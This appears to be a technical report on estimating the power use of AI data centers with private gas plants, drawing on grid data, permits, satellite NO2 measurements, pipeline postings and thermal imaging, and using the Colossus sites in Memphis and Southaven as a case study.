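Suppose a data center has a 150 MW grid connection and gas turbines with a combined nameplate capacity (the manufacturer's stated maximum output) of 400 MW. At full output from both, the site can draw 550 MW. An estimate based on the substation, the power lines and the region's load data would still be at most 150 MW.

| Operation | Grid import | Turbine output | Facility power |
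|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines off | 150 MW | 0 MW | 150 MW |
| Turbines carry most of the load | 50 MW | 350 MW | 400 MW |
| Site disconnects from the grid | 0 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| Both sources at full output | 150 MW | 400 MW | 550 MW |

Grid evidence shows only the second column. If the owner goes from the first row to the third, grid import falls by 150 MW while the site's draw rises by 250 MW. An analyst studying regional load might conclude that the data center had shut down. The last three rows would all violate a 300 MW cap on draw, but grid import is at or below 300 MW in every row.

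The 550 MW figure assumes the site has enough servers and cooling to use that much power, and wiring that lets it draw from both sources at once. If it can only switch between the grid and its generators, as some sites do, it is limited to 400 MW. The switching equipment is usually indoors, where outside observers can't see it, so an analyst checking compliance with a cap should assume the higher figure unless documents show otherwise.

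### Why counting the generators is not enough

An analyst can count the turbines and add their capacity to that of the grid connection. This gives a rough upper limit on the site's draw, but the actual draw could be anywhere below it.

Suppose the 400 MW comes from twenty turbines of 20 MW each. Data centers typically have one or two more units than they need, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 inventory of private power projects from the data company Cleanview. Hot weather also lowers a turbine's output, because hot air is thinner and the turbine takes in less of it. Makers usually state the output at 15 °C. At a typical loss of 0.7 percent for each degree above that, output at 35 °C is 14 percent lower. Operators may also run turbines below full power to leave room for a sudden rise in load.

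| What the analyst assumes | Turbine output | Facility power with 150 MW of grid import |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty run at nameplate capacity | 400 MW | 550 MW |
| Two are spares | 360 MW | 510 MW |
| Two are spares, and the air is at 35 °C | 310 MW | 460 MW |
| The same, with the other eighteen at 75 percent load | 232 MW | 382 MW |
| All twenty are backup for the grid | 0 MW | 150 MW |

The same twenty turbines are therefore compatible with a draw of half the 300 MW cap or nearly twice the cap.

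Actual projects show similar gaps between installed and usable power. The cloud company Nebius signed a deal for 328 MW of fuel cells, of which the supplier guarantees only about 250 MW. At the private plant that supplies Colossus 2, exhaust emissions rose more slowly than installed capacity. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a sign that only some of the turbines were running.

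How a turbine is used can also change over time. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is installing about 1 GW of gas generation so that training can begin before the full grid connection is ready. Thomas expects the turbines to become backups once the connection grows and proves reliable. Their average output would then fall to nearly zero, but a satellite image would still show the same machines.

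Diesel backup generators are no better a guide to load. Epoch AI warns that their capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Counting the generators can therefore underestimate a site's capacity.

Deducting spares is also unsafe when checking a cap on capacity, because an owner willing to risk an outage can run every turbine, and some turbines can produce more than their 15 °C rating on a cold night. Batteries can raise the peak further. Meta's planned 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, includes batteries that can deliver 339 MW and store 678 megawatt-hours. The generators and batteries together could supply up to 689 MW for two hours if the site's wiring allowed it, but the batteries would not raise the average over a longer period.

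### What the plants look like from above

Private plants differ in how easily an analyst can recognize them and estimate their capacity. The sizes below are for single units and come mostly from Thomas's inventory.

| Plant | Typical unit | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted gas turbine | 35 MW | Long trailers side by side, with air intakes and short exhaust stacks |
| Permanent gas turbine | 16 to 50 MW | Enclosures on concrete, each with a large air intake and a stack |
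| Gas engine | 0.4 to 4.5 MW | Rows of containers, or a long hall with many small stacks |
| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW | Dense rows of cabinets without tall stacks |
| Solar with batteries | Varies | Fields of panels, with rows of containers nearby |

Many of the turbines are aeroderivative, meaning their makers adapted them from aircraft engines. One supplier, ProEnergy, rebuilds engines of the type used in Boeing 747s into 50 MW generators. An analyst who can identify a turbine's model can look up its output. But Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, makes both a 16.5 MW model and a 38 MW model, and confusing them would change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

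Gas engines use pistons, like a car engine, and each produces much less power than a turbine. Supplying 400 MW takes about 90 of the largest type in the table or 200 of a common 2 MW type. Meta's plant in El Paso will use 813 generators of 450 kW each. From above, a row of gas engines can look like the diesel generators that most data centers keep for emergencies. A gas pipeline to the row suggests that they are gas engines. Engines also need radiators, and an analyst could mistake the radiator fans for the data center's cooling equipment.

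Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines, according to Thomas, so they are harder to detect from their exhaust. Their use is growing, and Oracle and its partner BorderPlex plan up to 2.45 GW of them at a Stargate site in New Mexico.

Solar panels are the hardest to hide. A site averaging 400 MW over a year would need about 1,600 MW of panels if they produced a quarter of their maximum on average. At 2.5 hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover 40 square kilometers, and the site would also need enormous batteries to run through the night. Developers often promise renewable power, but Thomas finds that they almost always build gas generation first. S&P Global estimates that gas fuels about 80 percent of the behind-the-meter resources that data centers are turning to.

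Any of these plants may also be outside the data center's fence. The gas plant that supplies Colossus 2 is about 1.5 km away, across a state border. An analyst who examined only the campus would miss the turbines and might mistake the private line for part of the public grid. Counting the line's conductors still gives an upper limit on the power it delivers, but it doesn't show where that power comes from, so the analyst should trace every line to its source before treating its capacity as grid import.

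### Why companies build their own power plants

Companies build these plants mainly because a grid connection takes too long. In the part of Virginia with the most data centers, the wait can be seven years. AEP's Ohio utility stopped making new agreements with data centers from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied the expected load. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, delaying 400 MW by a year would cost the owner at least $4 billion in revenue, so even an inefficient gas plant looks cheap by comparison.

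Officials have also begun to push companies toward private generation. Grist's *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act* reports that Texas Governor Greg Abbott blocked new data centers from connecting to the state's grid. The Trump administration has encouraged technology companies to supply their own power, according to Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*.

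Some buyers of the largest and most efficient gas turbines must wait until the early 2030s, and installation then takes one to two years. Smaller machines arrive much faster. GE Vernova says it can install its 35 MW trailer-mounted TM2500 in 14 days. At Colossus 1, mobile gas generators began arriving in June 2024, and the first group of GPUs had power by early September.

Private generation can be added quickly, which makes a cap harder to check. A new transmission line or substation gives an analyst months or years of warning, but a company with turbines available could add hundreds of megawatts between two quarterly satellite images and remove them before the next one.

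### How much private generation exists

Thomas lists 59 US projects with plans to generate their own power. The plans total about 89 GW of capacity, very little of which exists yet.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW |
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW |

The two Colossus sites account for 1,498 MW of the operating capacity. Stargate Abilene has another 360 MW, and a site in Sterling, Virginia, has 132 MW. The operating total is about a tenth of the 19.6 GW of facility power capacity in Epoch AI's directory, which also includes sites abroad. Grid evidence therefore still covers most large AI data centers but fails badly at some of the biggest.

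Martos (2026), who manages the gas plant tracker at the research group Global Energy Monitor, gives a much larger total. She counts 189 GW of planned gas capacity meant to power US data centers directly, nearly double the figure six months earlier. Of this, 16.9 GW is under construction, about fifteen times Thomas's figure.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. Global Energy Monitor includes any plant built mainly to serve data centers, whether it is behind the meter or merely dedicated to them. Thomas's 1,094 MW covers only power plants on which construction has started. He also describes about 7.8 GW as under construction, but that figure counts a project once work on the data center begins, even if satellite images show no generators. Global Energy Monitor's tracker also has a 50 MW threshold, which applies to a whole set of engines but seems to apply to each turbine separately. That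 would exclude 35 MW trailer-mounted turbines. The two inventories' totals therefore can't be used to confirm each other. The 189 GW also can't be used to check Thomas's 2 GW, because it leaves out operating plants.

In both inventories, plans far exceed construction. More than half of the data center projects in Global Energy Monitor's tracker have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Thomas estimates that about 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation, according to an Axios story quoted in Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. At that rate, 27 GW of his list or 57 GW of Martos's would get built, although a rate based on ordinary power plants may not apply to data centers. Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year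 later.

### What owners have to report

Official records could in principle supply the data on private generation that grid data lacks. The US has three main sources of these records, each with its own criteria for which plants it covers.

| Record | Private plants covered | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits | Most turbines and engines | Number, models and permitted emissions |
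| EIA's generator and fuel surveys | Plants of 1 MW or more with a grid connection | Capacity, fuel use and output, mostly once a year |
| Hourly emissions data | Mainly larger fossil-fuel plants that sell electricity and connect to the grid | Emissions, fuel use and output by the hour |

**Air permits** are the most useful of these for identifying equipment, because they often list exact turbine models. They describe what an owner may install and emit, but not what the plant produces on a given day. Owners can also accept emissions limits to stay below the "major source" thresholds and face less demanding state permitting. A permit also may not cover a whole site. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) describes a threatened lawsuit over how a San Antonio data center's private generation was divided for permitting.

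The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (January 2026) created a category for temporary turbines. The category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million Btu of fuel per hour and stay at one location for no more than 24 months. The fuel limit equals about 249 MW of heat, or roughly 90 MW of electricity at 36 percent efficiency, so a 35 MW trailer is well below it. The limit applies to each turbine, so a dozen of these trailers could supply 420 MW. EPA left permitting authorities to decide whether so many turbines in one place need tighter limits.

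The rule covers temporary turbines too. EPA considered exempting them fully but rejected that option, and turbines on trailers still count as stationary sources. A turbine that stays at a site longer than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period, including the first 24 months. The owner can't restart the 24-month count by moving the turbine within the site or replacing it with another temporary one.

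But the rule does reduce paperwork. The owner of a temporary turbine doesn't have to test its emissions every year. The owner only has to keep proof on site that the manufacturer certified the turbine and, for older turbines, that it was tested in the past five years. An outside analyst would not see those documents. EPA also exempted turbines from Title V, the federal operating permit program, if they are not major sources.

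A further change could exempt some turbines from permits entirely. The January rule excludes portable turbines that EPA regulates as "nonroad engines", a category of mobile source. The exclusion has no effect until EPA writes emission standards for such turbines, which will take a separate rulemaking, according to Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed in March 2026 that the agency was considering treating large on-site generators as mobile sources. The turbines would then no longer count as part of the site for permitting, and an analyst could lose the document that lists them.

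**Generation data** come from two EIA surveys, one of equipment and one of output and fuel. EIA requires a plant of at least 1 MW to file if its generators, or the facility they are in, connect to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A data center with a 150 MW grid connection and 400 MW of turbines would have to file even if it never sold any power. An islanded plant, meaning one with no grid connection, would not have to file. The rule is harder to apply when such a plant uses a private line to supply a data center that does have a grid connection, because the owner could argue that the two are separate facilities and that the plant need not file.

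Only a sample of plants report their output monthly, and the rest report once a year. Like utilities' annual sales figures, the filings therefore show averages but not peaks.

**Hourly emissions data** would be far better for checking power draw. Many large power plants have continuous emission monitoring systems (CEMS), which measure emissions in the stack, and EPA publishes the readings along with each plant's power output. Much of this reporting comes from the Acid Rain Program, which generally covers fossil-fuel generators whose operators sell electricity. New generators of 25 MW or less that burn clean fuel can usually get an exemption, so most gas engines would be outside the program even if their operators sold electricity.

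Szabo (2026) wrote in a July memo, *Clarification of Acid Rain Program Regulatory Provisions Concerning Islanded Power Generation Facilities*, that the Acid Rain Program does not apply to plants with no connection to the grid. One company had asked about a plant of around 500 MW that would sell all its power to a data center next door. The program's rules define a generator by reference to a 1990 federal survey form, which covered utilities that supply electricity "primarily for use by the public". Szabo reads this as requiring a grid connection. The memo is not a final decision about any plant, state rules may differ, and a plant that later connects to the grid may come under the program.

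Whether the Acid Rain Program covers the site with the 150 MW connection depends on who owns the turbines. If the data center's owner runs them and sells no electricity, the program appears not to apply. If another company runs them and sells the power to the data center, the program may apply to units above 25 MW. An islanded site with the same 400 MW of turbines would be outside both the program and the EIA surveys, and its air permit could be the only official public record of the plant.

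## Measuring how much a private power plant is producing

A private plant that appears in no generation records still has to burn fuel and release exhaust, and both rise with the power it produces. An analyst who can measure either one can calculate the plant's output:

**Output = nitrogen oxides per hour ÷ nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour**

**Output = fuel energy per hour ÷ fuel energy per kilowatt-hour**

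Most of the difficulty in estimating a plant's output from its fuel use or emissions is in knowing how much it burns or emits per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Similar gas turbines differ by perhaps 20 percent in the fuel they use per kWh, but by more than a factor of ten in the nitrogen oxides they emit, depending on how the owner treats the exhaust.

### Estimating emissions from orbit

The heat inside a gas turbine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, a mixture of nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). NO₂ absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, so a satellite can measure how much of it lies between the ground and space. NASA's TEMPO instrument takes this measurement every daylight hour over the contiguous US, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO data to estimate emissions from the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies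 Colossus 2.

A single image is too noisy, because errors in wind speed alone can put an estimate off by more than half. The researchers therefore averaged two weeks of images at a time, keeping only cloud-free hours with a wind of at least 3 meters per second. Since the wind changes direction, they first rotated each image around the plant so the plume always pointed the same way.

Memphis also produces NO₂. To remove the city's contribution from the images, the researchers estimated a background by averaging rotated images from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived. They scaled this background to match the new images upwind of the plant, then subtracted it to isolate the plume.

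The next step is to calculate how much gas the wind carries across a line drawn through the plume:

**NO₂ flow = NO₂ per meter of plume length × wind speed**

Fresh exhaust contains a lot of NO that has yet to turn into NO₂, and far downwind both gases turn into nitric acid, so the flow looks too small both close to the stacks and far away. Gauld and colleagues repeated the calculation at many distances, averaged the highest fifth of the results, and multiplied by 1.38 to include the NO.

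Finally, they tested the method on seven US power plants that have continuous monitors in their stacks. It underestimated the monitored emissions by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they multiplied the Southaven estimates by 1.78.

Suppose the plume contains 25 grams of NO₂ per meter of length, and the wind blows at 4 meters per second. Then 100 grams cross the line every second, or 360 kg an hour. Including the NO gives 497 kg an hour, and the correction raises that to 884 kg an hour.

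Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 ± 165 kg an hour, about 19 times the 47 kg they expected from the plant's March 2026 permit. Emissions peaked at about 1,250 kg an hour in August. But the permit covers 41 permanent turbines, all with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), an exhaust treatment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had it. The factor of 19 is therefore mainly due to missing exhaust treatment, and a plant producing exactly the expected amount of power could have emitted that much.

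The margin of ±165 kg covers the scatter between two-week periods and the spread of the correction across the seven test plants. Those plants are remote, so the researchers could use the air upwind as the background. The margin doesn't cover any extra error from subtracting a city's emissions.

### Converting emissions into power

Gauld and colleagues calculated an emission rate of 0.93 grams per kWh for the turbines without SCR by dividing 870 kg an hour by 933.5 MW, the average *installed capacity* of those turbines. Dividing the emissions by this rate to estimate output would therefore return the installed capacity. If the turbines ran at 60 percent load, they produced only 560 MW, and the true rate was 1.55 grams per kWh.

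Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, estimated the same plant's emissions from its operating records. They took the running hours that the operator's consultant reported for each turbine in June 2026, assumed the turbines ran at 80 percent load, and applied emission rates from permits, manufacturers and the EPA. They estimated 216 kg an hour for April to July, or 162 to 269 kg if the load was between 60 and 100 percent. The 216 kg figure is about a quarter of the satellite estimate, which they do not discuss.

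The table shows what 870 kg an hour would imply about the output of the turbines without SCR.

| Assumed emission rate | Basis | Implied output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 g per kWh | Stack test of a similar turbine in California | 2,420 MW |
| 0.46 g per kWh | Average for Southaven in Qiang and colleagues' inventory | 1,890 MW |
| 0.93 g per kWh | Installed capacity, from Gauld and colleagues | 935 MW |
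| 1.55 g per kWh | The same, at 60 percent load | 560 MW |

The first two outputs are impossible because the turbines without SCR had a combined nameplate capacity of only 1,540 MW even in August. Either the plant emitted less than 870 kg an hour, or its turbines emitted far more per kWh than the tested turbine did.

The correction factor cannot explain the whole gap. Without it, the satellite estimate would be 489 kg an hour, still more than twice the figure from the operating records. Qiang and colleagues' own satellite evidence also fits the higher estimate better. They simulated the plume of a public power plant 1.5 km from the turbines, which emitted about 20 kg an hour, and found that the plant would have had to emit about 65 times as much to cause the rise in NO₂ they observed. A source in roughly that place would therefore have needed to emit about 1,300 kg an hour. Under other assumptions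 about the chemistry, the figure ranges from about 1,100 to 1,800 kg.

They checked their lower estimate against the gas scheduled for delivery to the plant, and the two agreed. This supports their estimate of how much fuel the plant burned. It does not test the rates they used to convert gas into emissions, which came from the California stack tests, so it would not reveal turbines that emitted several times more per unit of fuel than the tested ones.

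By their estimate, the turbines without SCR delivered about 494 MW on average in June. At that output, emissions of 870 kg an hour would be nearly 1.8 grams per kWh, more than four times the tested rate. These turbines limit nitrogen oxides by injecting water into the flame, and EPA's standard factor for turbines with no controls works out to roughly 1.6 grams per kWh. The satellite estimate would be plausible if the water injection often worked badly, but otherwise it is probably too high. The temporary turbines have no continuous stack monitors that could settle the question.

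An analyst could avoid using emission rates by comparing NO₂ with the number of turbines on site. Qiang and colleagues did this for the 14 months after the first turbines arrived. NO₂ rose as turbines were added, but the relationship was uncertain. For a rise in NO₂ that their best estimate attributes to 500 MW of new turbines, the 95 percent interval runs from 310 to 1,600 MW.

The increase in NO₂ also varies with the season. It was 2.4 times as large in August and September as in April to July, although the capacity without SCR had grown by only about 20 percent. Weaker winds, which let the gas build up near its source, account for about a third of the difference.

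### What the satellite method can miss

Both studies are much better at detecting a power plant than at measuring how much it produces. Qiang and colleagues compared Southaven with 655 other US urban locations and found that its increase in NO₂ from April to July was the most anomalous. The increase also extended downwind of the turbines and grew as more arrived. An analyst could be confident from this evidence alone that a large new source was operating there.

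A cleaner plant would go undetected. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not have detected emissions at the permitted 47 kg an hour. Qiang and colleagues put their detection limit at about 100 kg an hour with four months of data. Turbines with SCR emit about 0.04 grams per kWh, so they would have to produce 2.5 GW to reach that limit. The limit assumes that the plant emitted 216 kg an hour during the study. If it emitted 870 kg an hour, the same calculation gives a limit of about 410 kg an hour, and a plant with SCR would have to produce around 10 GW to be detected.

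A 2025 permit application for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, lists ten gas turbines, each with SCR, and Qiang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in NO₂ there. An owner who installs SCR to satisfy an air regulator therefore also removes, perhaps unintentionally, the evidence an analyst would use.

TEMPO also needs sunlight, so it cannot help check a power cap at night, and an average over two weeks cannot reveal a short peak. It covers only North America. The European instrument TROPOMI observes the whole world, but only once a day, in the early afternoon. When Qiang and colleagues averaged four months of TROPOMI data, the increase at Southaven was clear, so an analyst could use the instrument to look for a plant with similar emissions in another country.

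### Calculating output from fuel

The fuel energy a plant uses for each unit of electricity is its heat rate. At 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kWh, a plant turns about 34 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. If it produces 500 MW all day, it generates 12 million kWh and burns 120 billion Btu of gas, or about 0.12 billion cubic feet. Pipelines measure gas in millions of Btu, so the reverse calculation is:

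**Average output in MW = million Btu per day ÷ (24 × million Btu per megawatt-hour)**

At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh, or 10 million Btu per MWh, a plant that burns 120,000 million Btu of gas a day produces an average of 120,000 ÷ (24 × 10) = 500 MW. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) barely affects this calculation, because a turbine needs almost the same amount of gas with or without it.

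The heat rate is still uncertain. For the turbines at Southaven without SCR, Qiang and colleagues tried values of 9, 11 and 13 million Btu per megawatt-hour. At those rates, a fuel delivery of 120,000 million Btu a day would generate 556, 455 or 385 MW. Turbines use more fuel per kWh at part load, so using the heat rate from a data sheet, which is usually measured at full power, tends to make the estimate too high.

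Data sheets can also mislead because manufacturers often leave out the energy in the exhaust's water vapor when they state a heat rate, while pipeline companies count it when they measure the energy in gas. An analyst who combines the two figures without converting will overestimate the output by about 11 percent. Even with both problems, the fuel estimate is far more precise than one from nitrogen oxides, if the analyst can find out how much gas the plant receives.

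### What gas pipelines publish

In the US, an analyst can sometimes use pipeline companies' public postings to see how much gas is scheduled for delivery to a private power plant. The federal rule in eCFR's *Reporting requirements for interstate pipelines* requires these companies to post the location and design capacity of every delivery point on their websites, along with the amount of gas scheduled there. Contract postings name the customer and give the quantity, duration and delivery points, and a quarterly index lists every customer with guaranteed service.

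Sources differ on how public the scheduled amounts are. INGAA (2024), the trade association of the interstate pipelines, describes volumes scheduled for delivery as information on a customers-only website. But Qiang and colleagues got daily figures for the Southaven plant from its pipeline's public postings, so at least one company publishes them. In May 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, issued *Standards for Business Practices of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* (2026), which is meant to simplify access to public data that help gas and electricity companies coordinate.

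Scheduled gas is the amount customers have arranged to take, but they may take more or less. INGAA lists these imbalances among the data that only customers can see. FERC once proposed that pipelines also post the actual daily flow at major points, but the current rule mainly requires scheduled amounts. The difference between scheduled and actual gas could matter on a single day, but it should be small over several weeks, since a customer can't keep taking gas it hasn't arranged for. A daily total also doesn't show changes within the day. A plant running at 700 MW for 12 hours and 300 MW for the other 12 would burn about as much gas as one running steadily at 500 MW.

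An analyst can isolate a plant's fuel use only if the plant has its own delivery point. The Southaven plant has one on the Texas Gas Transmission pipeline. The contracted capacity there rose on May 7, 2026, the same month the turbines reached about 1.5 GW, and this is independent evidence that the plant was expanding. Once the permanent turbines start up, the same delivery point may supply both them and the existing turbines, and the pipeline's postings would show only their combined fuel use.

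Colossus 1's gas use is harder to measure. The site takes its gas from an existing 16-inch city main, according to the Memphis utility (MLGW, 2025). An interstate pipeline's postings would probably show only the total gas delivered to the utility, which also supplies homes and factories. The analyst would then have to subtract those customers' use, as with regional electricity load.

The rule doesn't cover pipelines that operate within a single state, which matters most in Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Transfer to Supply Natural Gas to AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reports that the Oasis Pipeline, which runs within the state, will supply up to 450,000 million Btu a day to a planned data center near San Marcos. At 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour, that could support 1,875 MW. The pipeline's owner announced the maximum gas supply itself, but like a substation's rating, this figure doesn't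 show how much the site will use.

Public data are scarcer in Europe. EU rules require gas network operators to publish flows at most entry and exit points but exempt exit points that serve a single final customer, the ones an analyst would need. In a country that publishes nothing, the analyst might still see a pipeline under construction and estimate its capacity from its diameter and likely pressure, though this would again give only an upper limit on the gas flow.

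Some trailer-mounted turbines of the type used at Southaven can also run on fuel oil, which would not appear in any pipeline's postings. But the deliveries would be hard to hide, because running 500 MW on oil at the same heat rate would take roughly 100 tanker trucks a day.

### Hot stacks, vapor, carbon dioxide and noise

A thermal camera can show which turbines are running, because the models at Southaven emit exhaust at roughly 450 to 530 °C. Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* reports that footage from early 2026 showed more than a dozen of the 27 turbines parked at the plant running. An analyst who assumed that all 27 were running could have overestimated the output by up to a factor of two.

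The operating records for June 2026 cover 59 turbines. Of these, 52 ran at some point during the month, but their running time totaled 21,439 hours, so an average of only about 30 were running at once. An analyst without the records would have gotten a similar number by counting the running turbines on several flights at different hours.

The turbine count and running hours don't show each turbine's load, and a stack is hot whether its turbine runs at 60, 80 or 100 percent. Qiang and colleagues assume 80 percent load, which puts the whole plant's average output in June at about 617 MW. It would be 463 MW at 60 percent load and 772 MW at full load.

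**Water vapor** can reveal more about load, but mostly at other kinds of power plant. Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emission estimates for individual facilities worldwide, uses the visible plumes from cooling towers and from scrubbers that remove sulfur from coal smoke. It trains image-recognition software on satellite pictures of plants that report their hourly generation, so that the software can estimate the share of capacity in use from the plume. It then applies the software to plants that don't report. Multiplying the estimated share by a plant's capacity gives its output, and an emission factor for the fuel converts the output into carbon dioxide emissions.

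Each picture captures one moment, so the accuracy of the monthly estimate depends on the number of clear pictures. Suppose a plant ran at full power half the time and was off the rest, and the software could always tell which. Ten pictures taken at random moments would still give a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The error would be smaller for a plant that supplies a data center steadily.

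The larger problem is that a simple gas turbine has no cooling tower or scrubber, and its exhaust is usually too hot and dry to form a visible plume. For plants without a usable plume, Climate TRACE has to rely on capacity and typical utilization, which cannot show whether a particular plant is exceeding a limit. The plume method could work for a combined-cycle plant with cooling towers, if the analyst can tell the plant's towers from the data center's.

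**Carbon dioxide** would avoid the main weakness of nitrogen oxides, because SCR doesn't remove it and nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves the stack as CO₂. Natural gas releases about 53 kg per million Btu, so a 500 MW plant with a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh emits around 265 metric tons an hour. But the plant's contribution is hard to measure because the atmosphere already contains so much CO₂. In a wind of 3 meters per second, a plume 4 km wide would add about 6 grams to the roughly 6.5 kg already above each square meter, an increase of 0.1 percent. By comparison, the turbines at Southaven raised the NO₂ around them by about half.

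Measuring closer to the stacks helps because the plume has had less time to spread. If the plume were 100 meters wide, the same emissions would raise the total carbon dioxide in the column of air there by nearly 4 percent. A satellite with small enough pixels, or an aircraft flying through the plume, would have a better chance of measuring that increase. The analyst would still need an accurate wind speed, since a 20 percent error in wind speed causes a 20 percent error in the emissions estimate.

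Noise is easy to notice but is a poor measure of a power plant's output. Southaven residents are suing over noise from the data centers and surrounding facilities, which Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) quotes as "inescapable and pervasive." Loudness rises slowly with the number of turbines, so going from 24 identical turbines to 30 adds 25 percent to the output but only about 1 decibel to the noise. A change in the wind can easily alter the level at a distant microphone by more than that. Pitch also reveals little about output, because a turbine connected to a 60-hertz generator turns it at the same speed whether the load is light or heavy.

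## The Colossus sites: what outsiders could tell, and when

The two Colossus data centers in Memphis are a good test of these methods because analysts, journalists, scientists and environmental lawyers have all tried to estimate their power use. Colossus 1 has both a grid connection and its own gas turbines. Colossus 2 still had no utility power in May 2026 and ran on the gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Outsiders often published estimates before official figures came out, so the accuracy and speed of those estimates can be checked.

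### Colossus 1

When xAI started Colossus 1 in September 2024, the utility's existing substation could supply only 8 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a timeline of the site, estimates 139 MW of IT power that month and 278 MW by February 2025, when Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had announced 200,000 GPUs. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the February figure implies about 389 MW of facility power. An image from March 6 shows the second substation, planned at 150 MW, almost connected. An analyst who looked only at the grid supply in February would therefore have underestimated the site's capacity by a factor of nearly fifty.

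On March 31, 2025, a photographer for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law group, took aerial pictures of the turbines making up the difference. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, published that April, reports 35 turbines, more than xAI had sought permits for, with a combined capacity of 422 MW.

The photographs didn't show how many of the 35 turbines were running. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, SELC also released thermal images in April that showed more than 30 in operation. At the average size of 12 MW, 30 turbines could supply about 360 MW at full power, or 217 MW at 60 percent load. The higher figure is close to the 389 MW estimated from the chips, but the thermal images don't show what load the turbines were running at.

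Accounts of the permits conflict. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, while SELC said in April 2025 that the company had no permit. Floodlight reports that county officials argued the turbines didn't need one, which fits SELC's account better. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

xAI then removed most of the turbines. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an image from October 19, 2025, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of both sites, reports 12 in an image from May 13, 2026. They can produce about 198 MW. With 300 MW from the grid, the site could draw roughly 500 MW, which is close to the 476 MW of facility power implied by Epoch AI's current estimate of 340 MW of IT power.

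Colossus 1 also has batteries, whose output is hard to judge from above. Cleanview estimates that 119 Tesla battery units there can deliver about 120 MW, but its timeline lists an earlier set of 168 units at 324 MW, nearly twice as much per unit.

Dating the grid supply was also hard. Epoch AI assumes that the third substation began supplying the building on November 7, 2025, because the utility expected to switch it on that fall. An image from October 19 still shows construction in the substation yard, and the first listed image that shows its cables connected is from February 11, 2026. The extra 150 MW could have arrived at any point between those dates.

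### Colossus 2 and the plant across the border

SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* dates the project to March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on August 22. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports 121 on September 8. Both groups estimated that the chillers could support about 200 MW, so outsiders knew the rough scale of the first phase within six months.

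The building had cooling for 200 MW but no comparable grid supply, which was a strong sign of private generation. According to Cleanview, the Memphis utility reported in May 2025 that xAI had not made a final request for power and that the utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. The upper option suggested the scale of xAI's plans a year before the site reached it.

The generators were about 1.5 km from the data center, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. The old plant's high-voltage lines still run to a public power plant nearby, so an analyst could have mistaken them for a grid supply to the data center. Cleanview reports that the generators' power reaches the data center over separate medium-voltage lines.

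Epoch AI's images show that several turbines were in place but not fully connected on September 8, and they appear connected by October 19. State regulators had known of the plan since at least July 2025, when they wrote that they understood the turbines would be mobile and temporary.

### Counting the turbines at Southaven

| Turbines | Date the count describes | Where the count came from | When it became public |
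|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (at least 495 MW) | December 2025 | xAI's statement, later the NAACP's lawsuit | January 2026 |
| 33 | May 2026 | The NAACP's request for an injunction | May 2026 |
| 46 | Spring 2026 | State regulators | Spring 2026 |
| 59 | May 13, 2026 | Satellite image, later regulators' emails | July 14, 2026 (emails) |
| 69 (1,771 MW) | Late July 2026 | State order listing each turbine | End of July 2026 |

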